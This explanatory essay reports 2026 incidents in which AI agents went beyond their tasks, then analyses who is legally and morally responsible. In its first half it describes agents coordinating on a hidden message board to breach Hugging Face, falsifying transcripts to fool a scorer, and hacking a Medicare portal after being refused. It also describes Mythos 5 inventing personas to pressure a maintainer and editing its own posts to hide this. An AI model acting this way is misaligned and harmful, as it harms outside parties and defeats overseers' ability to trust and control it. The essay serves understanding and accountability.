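The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the test's builders suspected a few exercises were impossible. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. The unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another, so the trouble was concentrated in exercises where honest attempts were failing.

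The scoring gave agents little reason to stop. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent that couldn't answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays their finding from a Fortune article of 16 October. In an invented example, a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and cheating has a 5% chance of working, so giving up scores 0 and cheating scores 0.05 on average. If getting caught scored −1 instead, cheating would average 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.90, and giving up would be the better choice. Knox thinks the scoring was probably one reason for the behaviour, though this example doesn't show that any agent did the calculation.

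OpenAI's training may have encouraged it as well. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program. It broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI says training reinforced this kind of behaviour in the research model and may have made it more likely to use similar methods in July.

OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards it puts on its public products. It later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had since improved the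 monitors and knew what to look for.

One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using the board to move around the network, but the staff on call let the tests continue. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. The security team closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and allowed the tests to resume. According to OpenAI, the people leading that response didn't know the board existed or understand why the messages mattered, although colleagues had seen the board weeks earlier.

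The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found out that its own agents were the attackers.

### What the agents added

Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate. According to Greenblatt, one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately and posted the first message on the new board. More than fifty others joined within a few hours, and eventually about 1,200 used it. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own exercises so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training in which it had taught agents to work in teams, though the agents decided to cooperate here without being taught to.

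The agents also chose their own target. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise by cheating. But some had read a research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked and then trick it. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* is right that they treated Hugging Face as a shortcut rather than an end in itself, but it still describes them as looking for solutions, as many people first assumed. The scorer OpenAI was using made no such check on how flags were found, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores, and it did not serve OpenAI's purpose either.

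The agents also tried to hide their cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records Greenblatt's team found were small and easy to spot. The agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, though people rely on the same transcripts. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did.

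Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and waited. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Because the same kind of model could refuse under the same general conditions, it is harder to argue that the test made the attack inevitable.

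### Who could have seen it coming?

OpenAI could have prevented some of the agents' behaviour without predicting it, so the table below needs separate columns for prediction and prevention.

The general danger was already known. OpenAI's account explains what happened by reusing the example of the boat-racing program from 2016. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had "broken out of sandboxes before". Signs of coordination had also appeared earlier outside the company. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that in May took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated its administrator's username.

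But some of the agents' behaviour surprised researchers who study it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, lists five things she had got wrong. She had expected a few separate escapes and incidental notes, not large teams. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and had never seen agents go to such lengths to cover up misbehaviour.

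| What happened | Did anyone foresee the danger? | Could anyone have foreseen it? | Could anyone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set exercises that no model had solved, with very large budgets | In part: the test's builders suspected that some were impossible | Yes, cheating on hard tests was a known problem | Yes, by rewarding agents that stopped and reported the difficulty |
| People left out safeguards and monitoring | In part: staff knew that models had escaped before | Yes | Yes, the company already had both |
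| People let the tests continue after warnings | In part: one team had seen the board and the internet access in May | Yes | Yes, by stopping the tests |
| People's training rewarded some break-ins | In general, but apparently not in these cases | In part | In part, because checking every training task is hard |
| Agents coordinated | Not on this scale | In part, from late May | Yes, by acting on the first board |
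| Agents chose Hugging Face | There is no sign that anyone did | Not the company, but an online search for ways to cheat was likely | Yes, by keeping them off the internet or stopping the tests |
| Agents concealed their cheating | Not in so elaborate a form | In part | In part, with records that agents cannot alter |

The last column supports OpenAI's critics more than the middle ones do. People could have stopped most of what the agents did, mainly by watching them and halting the tests. Far fewer people could have predicted what the agents would do. Better foresight might have helped with the exercises and the scoring, but no amount of it would have let OpenAI know to warn Hugging Face in particular.

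The table was also compiled with hindsight. Staff at a company that runs many tests at once see a lot of odd behaviour, most of which turns out not to matter. That partly excuses the team in May, but it is a weaker excuse for the decision on 27 June, because a security alert had already led staff to the board by then.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

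The agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models, so one row of the table applies here as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time. But the published accounts describe no swarm, and nobody had set a hacking exercise. When the agent was refused, it looked for a way around the refusal. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* quotes the Australian prime minister as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

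It is therefore harder to say that someone should have expected this. Someone who tells an agent to attack software has an obvious reason to worry about what else it will attack, but someone who asked for figures on medical spending in June 2026 did not. OpenAI as a company was better placed than that person to expect it, because one of its teams had seen agents break internet restrictions about three weeks earlier. It could have kept the usual safeguards on, or made the agent ask before trying to enter any system that had denied it access.

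People were entirely responsible for the slow response. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent, according to documents the Australian government released in November. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the email. He also called the hack "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that a model can cause an international incident without exceptional ability if it keeps trying and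 nobody is monitoring it.

### The UK's 122 test runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out how much the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

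Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such an action, compared with one of Sol's 35 runs and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so the nine Mythos 5 runs weren't nine separate decisions to misbehave. AISI says the actions came primarily from one sustained line of activity. The share of runs is therefore a poor guide to how often a fresh agent would start such activity by itself.

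AISI's contribution resembled OpenAI's in some ways. In a number of runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It had thought that models with safety training might not need such instructions. In simulated tests AISI published later, one sentence about scope greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks, which suggests that the omission mattered. But the mistake in the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

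AISI says it did not anticipate that agents would turn their internet access against real people. It could have come closer to anticipating this, because the behaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider whether open access was still an acceptable risk. General security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour, which suggests that a purpose-built monitor could have ended them sooner.

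In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating these cases as the same. OpenAI's agents got out of containment, whereas AISI had itself provided the way out. In both cases, he says, nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

### The quarrel over "rogue"

Newspapers mostly described these incidents as AI "going rogue". The legal scholar Deven Desai says that agents do not go rogue, and that the term makes companies look helpless. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls it a "convenient framing" in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says it credits models with an intent they don't have, and so excuses a company that neglected basic engineering.

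The table gives them a good deal of support. OpenAI had monitors it didn't run and warnings it didn't act on, and it says the incident "should never have occurred". Khlaaf's claim that basic precautions could have "perfectly" prevented it seems a little strong, because the sandbox failed through flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI had weeks in which to stop the test, and the AI couldn't have attacked anyone after that.

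Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related point in Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That is fair about the skills the agents used and the permissive conditions at AISI. It doesn't explain why the agents attacked people outside the exercise, and it doesn't fit the Medicare case, because that agent had been asked for research. Loris Degioanni, whose company sells security software, comes closer to an explanation in Live Science. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is agents filling gaps that people left in their instructions. But agents can fill those gaps in different ways, and some of OpenAI's agents did so by refusing.

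Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, wrote the best-known statement on the other side for The New York Times in September 2026. He doesn't think AI has become sentient, but he denies that it is "simply a tool of its wielder". DT Next carried the essay in English, and the Mexican newspaper Vanguardia published it in Spanish as *Trabajé en seguridad en OpenAI*.

Adler is right about the lower half of the table. The agents recruited other agents, which a tool like a hammer can't do, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as the target. Listing only human decisions would explain how the agents got the chance to attack, but not why they attacked that company or why so many of them did it together. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the agents could do all this without having minds. In the same essay, Adler also faults OpenAI for failing to respond adequately to three separate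 alarms, and he asks for records that agents can't secretly alter.

Desai and Adler disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Desai is talking about who could have prevented the harm and Adler about what produced it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security, which fits both views.

Calling an agent "rogue" can still shift blame. When a bank employee makes huge unauthorised bets, people call him a rogue trader and also ask why nobody at the bank was checking. The phrase shifts some of the blame from the bank to him, and he can go to prison for what he did. If the word shifts blame from OpenAI to an agent, the blame falls on something that can't be held responsible.

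Calling the agent a tool can also deflect blame from the company. In The Indian Express, the lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar accuses companies of calling a system autonomous when the harm is spectacular and a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. OpenAI has used language close to both descriptions. In August it wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed", and in October Kwon told the Australian inquiry that agents can be "used in an accidental way". But he had opened the hearing with an apology, so in this instance the company still accepted fault.

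Comparing different operators helps to separate causes that lie with the operator from causes that lie with the agent. AISI is a different operator from OpenAI, with safety as its main job, and Mythos 5 comes from a different developer, yet the agents still targeted outsiders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, takes the spread across developers as a sign that the behaviour is hard to remove. He points out in Scientific American that the companies have enormous financial reasons to get rid of it and haven't managed to. The comparison is imperfect because both organisations had removed safeguards and neither was watching closely enough. A more careful operator would probably have prevented the damage in each case, but the tendency would have remained and the operator would have had to keep guarding against it.

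People disagree about how alarming this is. To Cotra, the Hugging Face attack feels more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, because the agents cooperated on such long and ambitious projects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that much would depend on the organisations deploying AI, and have since changed their minds on some points. According to the Indian Express, they admit that companies applied basic controls less well than they had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. But they don't think people are losing control, because the agents were still pursuing tasks that people had given them and people could still intervene. OpenAI did stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended about a week earlier.

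## Who answers for harm that nobody intended?

OpenAI failed to act on several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it isn't hard to find people to blame. Blame would be harder to assign if everyone had taken reasonable care and an agent had still done something nobody expected. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that learning machines will produce more and more cases like that.

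### Control and knowledge

Matthias starts from the ordinary view that we can fairly blame someone for what happened only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With most machines, we can use this view to decide who is at fault. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, she is at fault, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because no user could have expected it. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine to the user by providing instructions, and whoever has control takes the blame.

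A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of an office tower lift that adapts to the traffic in the building. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to wait there, and afterwards it should learn to stop doing so. It can find out what works only by trying things, so some mistakes are unavoidable. One day it leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift's behaviour that day depended on what it had learned since the sale.

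Matthias adds that people often can't supervise such machines. Some machines work too fast, and others have information that the supervisor lacks. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist would be pointless if a pathologist had to check every result.

The argument depends on what counts as knowing. The lift's maker couldn't have known that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could have known that such lifts sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias argues that this second kind of knowledge doesn't help settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. But we can blame people for taking a risk even if they couldn't know exactly what harm would follow, as with the farmer who burns stubble on a windy day. Matthias comes close to granting this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer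 might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

That leaves a smaller responsibility gap than the one Matthias describes. It covers cases in which someone took a risk worth taking and did what they reasonably could to reduce it, but harm followed anyway. Matthias expects many such cases because he thinks society can't do without learning machines. His view is plausible for machines that diagnose cancer, but much less so for toys.

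### The robot dog and its designers

Matthias's best-known example is a toy robot dog that learns to gallop and injures a child. He only asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the robot the ability to gallop and the goal of saving its battery, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

They are surely right about this robot. Anyone who sells a moving toy for use around children should expect it to run into a child eventually, whatever gait it has learned. Their reply works less well as a general answer, because the missing goal is easy to name once the child is hurt. Adding a goal doesn't always work either. Anthropic presumably tried to train Mythos 5 not to harm strangers, yet in AISI's simulation the model could generate text stating that an attack would harm a real person and still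 carry it out.

Designers who can't list every danger can still limit the damage from the ones they missed. For example, a 200-gram robot dog is unlikely to injure anybody, however it learns to run.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) points out that people hold one another responsible not only by blaming but also by asking for explanations and demanding that someone put things right. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* claims more cautiously that using autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem.

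Matthias gives an example of a harmless gap. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with each signal taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, society bears the cost, and few people would find this disturbing. A gap is more troubling when one person takes the risk and a stranger suffers the loss. If an agent breaks into someone's website, the victim never agreed to the risk, while the agent's owner hoped to benefit from its work. That seems a good reason to make the owner pay, even if the owner is not to blame.

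By 2023, Matthias's own remedy was mostly about people, and Johnson and Verdicchio would have little reason to object to it. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thought closing the gap would mean tackling companies such as Google and Apple, as well as the rich, "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Weapons and war crimes

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes a case in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. If a pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. But the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly answer for the deaths. He thinks a just war requires someone who can, so armies shouldn't use such weapons.

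One could object that the officer is to blame after all. If she had read the programmers' warning, sending the aircraft was reckless, much like firing artillery into a town without looking. But this objection also implies that she shouldn't have sent it, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the weapon.

### Blaming the nearest person

When it is unclear who deserves the blame, it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Someone with little control takes the blame, which protects the company and the reputation of its technology. The nurse blamed for a medical chatbot's bad advice is in this position.

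The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, whose job was to take over if something went wrong. Uber's engineers had turned off the car's automatic emergency braking, but prosecutors charged the driver and decided not to charge the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that drove itself nearly all the time, and people are bad at staying alert in jobs like that.

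Companies that use AI agents can easily give someone the job of approving more actions than he can review. Suppose a clerk has to approve every action of an agent that takes hundreds of them an hour. The records will show that a human approved everything, although the clerk can't have read most of it. Before blaming him for a bad approval, we should ask whether he had time to understand the request and the authority to refuse it.

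### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law has a similar gap. Suppose a US health charity buys an AI agent from a developer, and a researcher at the charity asks it for figures on public spending on medicines. A government statistics website blocks the agent's request. The agent finds a flaw in the site, gets in and copies some unpublished tables, and the agency that runs the site spends $100,000 investigating and repairing the damage. OpenAI's agent did something similar to the Medicare portal in June 2026, but OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Here the developer and the charity are separate, so we can consider each one's responsibility.

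If the researcher had broken in herself, prosecutors could charge her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Les Leopold explains in an opinion article for Common Dreams why it is harder to charge someone when an agent breaks in. The Act punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorisation, with sentences ranging from one to twenty years. But the researcher intended only to get some figures, and the developer only to sell a useful product. Even the parts of the Act that deal with careless damage apply only if the access was intentional. The agent may have planned the break-in step by step, but nobody can prosecute it because it is not a legal person.

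In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect agents to become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. In the charity's case, such an action has taken place, but no human performed it.

Prosecutors might try to infer intent from what the developer knew. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a rule from American civil law under which someone who acts while substantially certain of a result counts as having intended it. Suppose the developer's tests showed that the agent breaks into a website in 0.5% of research tasks, and customers run 1,000 such tasks. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, so the developer could be almost certain that a break-in would happen without knowing when or where. But a large car manufacturer is just as certain that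 some of its cars will kill people, and hardly anyone thinks it intends those deaths. Knowing how often a harm will occur is better evidence of carelessness than of intent.

Leopold wants prosecutors to test the Act in court anyway, because he thinks one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour almost overnight. He may be right about the effect, but others are warier. Keith reports in *Panel* (2026) that participants at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent had done something unlawful. The intent requirement also protects ordinary users such as the researcher, who could otherwise go to prison for asking about medicines.

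### Judging conduct instead of intent

Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, think courts should stop looking for an AI program's intentions, because it has none. They would have courts use two methods already applied to companies and partnerships, which don't have a single mind either. Courts either treat a company as if it had intended something or compare its conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Under this approach, an AI agent would be like an employee who has no intentions but can still hurt people, and whoever put it to work would have to answer for the harm. Ayres and Balkin also insist that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human worker with a program.

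Part of their reasoning concerns freedom. American courts sometimes require proof of what a speaker was thinking, because people who fear lawsuits might keep quiet about things worth saying. It's true that a program has no such freedom to lose, but the people who use it could still be deterred. A small charity might give up on agents altogether if it had to pay for every unexpected harm they caused, so the standard a court applies matters a great deal.

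**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. To recover its $100,000 from the developer, the agency would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell short of that duty and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. A court would probably ask whether the developer had tested what its agent does when a website refuses it. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly call such a test unusual. The charity has a better defence, since a small organisation can reasonably rely on the developer's settings unless it has had some warning. The agency's case might be weakest on the loss itself, because nobody was hurt, no equipment broke, and courts in many places are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

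A developer that had tested its agent thoroughly would probably win. The agency would then bear its own costs, which is roughly what Matthias's gap looks like in a negligence case.

**Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers pay for the harm that defective products cause. One common test for a defective design weighs its risks against its usefulness. If the developer could have made the agent stop and ask whenever a website refused it, without making it much less useful, a design that lacks this feature is probably defective. A warning in the manual that the agent may break into things wouldn't excuse the defect. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to customers, Ayres and Balkin would give each company duties based on its part in the product. But an AI system may not qualify as a product. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade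 Commission (FTC) who spoke at the caucus event, said these claims could succeed if it does. Another obstacle is that product liability, like negligence, mainly covers injuries and damaged property.

Under **strict liability**, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If they applied it to agents, the agency would only need to prove that the agent caused the loss.

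Strict liability can also change how often people use agents. Suppose a very careful developer's agent still breaks into a website once in every 10,000 tasks, at a cost of $100,000 each time, or an average of $10 a task. Under negligence, the website owners pay the $10, because the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays it and will probably pass it on in the price, so customers will stop using the agent for tasks worth only $5 to them. This is an advantage, because those tasks cause more harm than they are worth, but some useful work will also stop if courts set the damages too high.

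Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep intent legally relevant. They cite experiments in which agents stuck to their goals and developed new strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They don't want to make the AI a legal person. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate an AI's legal status from how the law attributes its conduct to developers, deployers and others. So a court could call the break-in intentional without giving the agent any rights, but it would still have to decide whose intention it was. If the court attributed the intention to the charity, the charity would appear to have intended a break-in because one of its researchers had asked for some figures.

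Others have proposed legal personhood for AI agents, which might let the agency sue the agent itself. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Legal systems have treated some non-humans as persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but each had human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholders, and it has no money unless somebody gives it some.

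### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends a form of strict liability to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also considers a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it is defective, so the maker of Matthias's lift couldn't escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed.

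Yet the directive wouldn't help a European agency in the same position as the American one. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not the cost of investigating a break-in. If the agent had wiped someone's family photographs instead, that person might have a claim.

The directive also lets a company escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer could use the defence for a harmful behaviour that no existing test would have revealed, which would bring back part of the gap in liability.

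### "The AI did it"

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and it refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

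In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, but he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

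The decision is often quoted, but it settles little about agents. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada never explained its argument properly. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on what the airline's website said about its fares, whereas the agency in the earlier example isn't the charity's customer and relied on nothing the charity told it.

California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

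The statute is aimed at a particular legal defence. If a painter leaves a ladder outside a house and a burglar climbs it, the painter may be able to argue that the burglar's free decision was the real cause of the theft. A developer might similarly argue that its agent's decision came between its own work and the harm. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that nobody had yet tested this defence in court. Supporters wanted to settle the matter early, and one group pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

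TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The final text doesn't support this objection. In an example from the legislature's analysis, navigation software accelerates into a closed road and injures a pedestrian, who would still have to show flaws in the company's design or testing. A careful developer can therefore still win a negligence case in California, which can leave the victim without compensation.

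The statute leaves courts with a problem. A developer may not argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and both arguments can describe the same event. The analysis suggests that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, while the statute expressly lets them bring evidence about foreseeability. The sensible reading is probably that the developer must show why a competent company couldn't have anticipated the danger, not just that the agent chose its own steps.

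A jury can also divide the fault among several parties. Suppose it finds the developer 70% at fault for poor testing, the charity 20% for giving the agent unlimited internet access, and the agency 10% for leaving a known flaw in its website. The agency could then recover $90,000 of its $100,000. None of the fault goes to the agent. As Rieke told the caucus event, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." He thought the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could also apply, and such a case would also be about the company's conduct.

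### Australia's response

Nobody has faced charges over the Medicare break-in. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but that is the outlet's own wording, and no court has decided the question.

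The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September 2026 and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One is to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

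In the charity's case, a developer that had neglected its testing would be guilty of this offence, but the charity, which developed nothing, and the researcher would not be. That seems about right, because only the developer could have changed how the agent tended to behave. But a developer that had taken reasonable steps would also be innocent, so some harmful conduct would still go unpunished.

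Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun fits a developer that didn't bother to test its model, but it is less fair to one that did. A gun's owner can open it and see whether it's loaded, whereas a developer may run every test it has and still not know what its model will do.

None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator and compulsory incident reporting, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The new offence is only an option for officials to study. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government has not released the review's findings, so outsiders can't check how well they support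 the recommendations.

Compulsory reporting may matter as much as the new offence, because victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone. Companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. Without that protection, they would have a good reason to keep quiet about incidents.

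### When the harm is too large to pay for

Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of AI agents' mistakes. The harder questions, in Chesterman's view, arise when delegation becomes loss of control, including whether anyone could afford to pay for the harm.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It could halve the risk by spending $200 million on safety. That would reduce the expected damage by $500 million, which is more than it costs, but would save the company only $25 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore refuse, even under strict liability.

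Compulsory insurance might help, because insurers would have their own money at stake and could charge careful developers less. Participants at the caucus event discussed a model from the American nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, the operator of a nuclear power station buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a common fund. The two layers together cover about $16 billion. Above that, the operators are not liable, and Congress decides what to do about the remaining losses.

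Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar fund might encourage AI developers to watch one another, which could help because outsiders know so little about what happens inside these companies. But the limit on liability leaves the public to bear the largest losses, since a $16 billion fund would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion disaster.

Experts at the event also doubted that insurers could work out what to charge. AI changes quickly, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Different companies' systems may also share weaknesses. Insurers can afford to cover house fires because houses mostly burn down one at a time. If one flaw affected agents at thousands of companies, insurers could face all the claims in the same week.

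The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested another way to make companies take very large risks into account. Courts would order them to pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, while the companies still exist and can pay. The Medicare break-in might be a candidate, since the Australian prime minister called its direct implications minor but warned that there could be more serious ones elsewhere. It would be difficult for a court to estimate how close a minor accident came to being a disaster, and the two sides' experts would probably give very different estimates.

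Weil's proposal at least collects the money in advance. Ordinary compensation depends on survivors to claim it and courts that can enforce their orders. Even a trillion-dollar fund would not help people who died in the disaster or who lived under a system that no court could control.

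## Does talk of AGI in fact shift blame or attention away from people?

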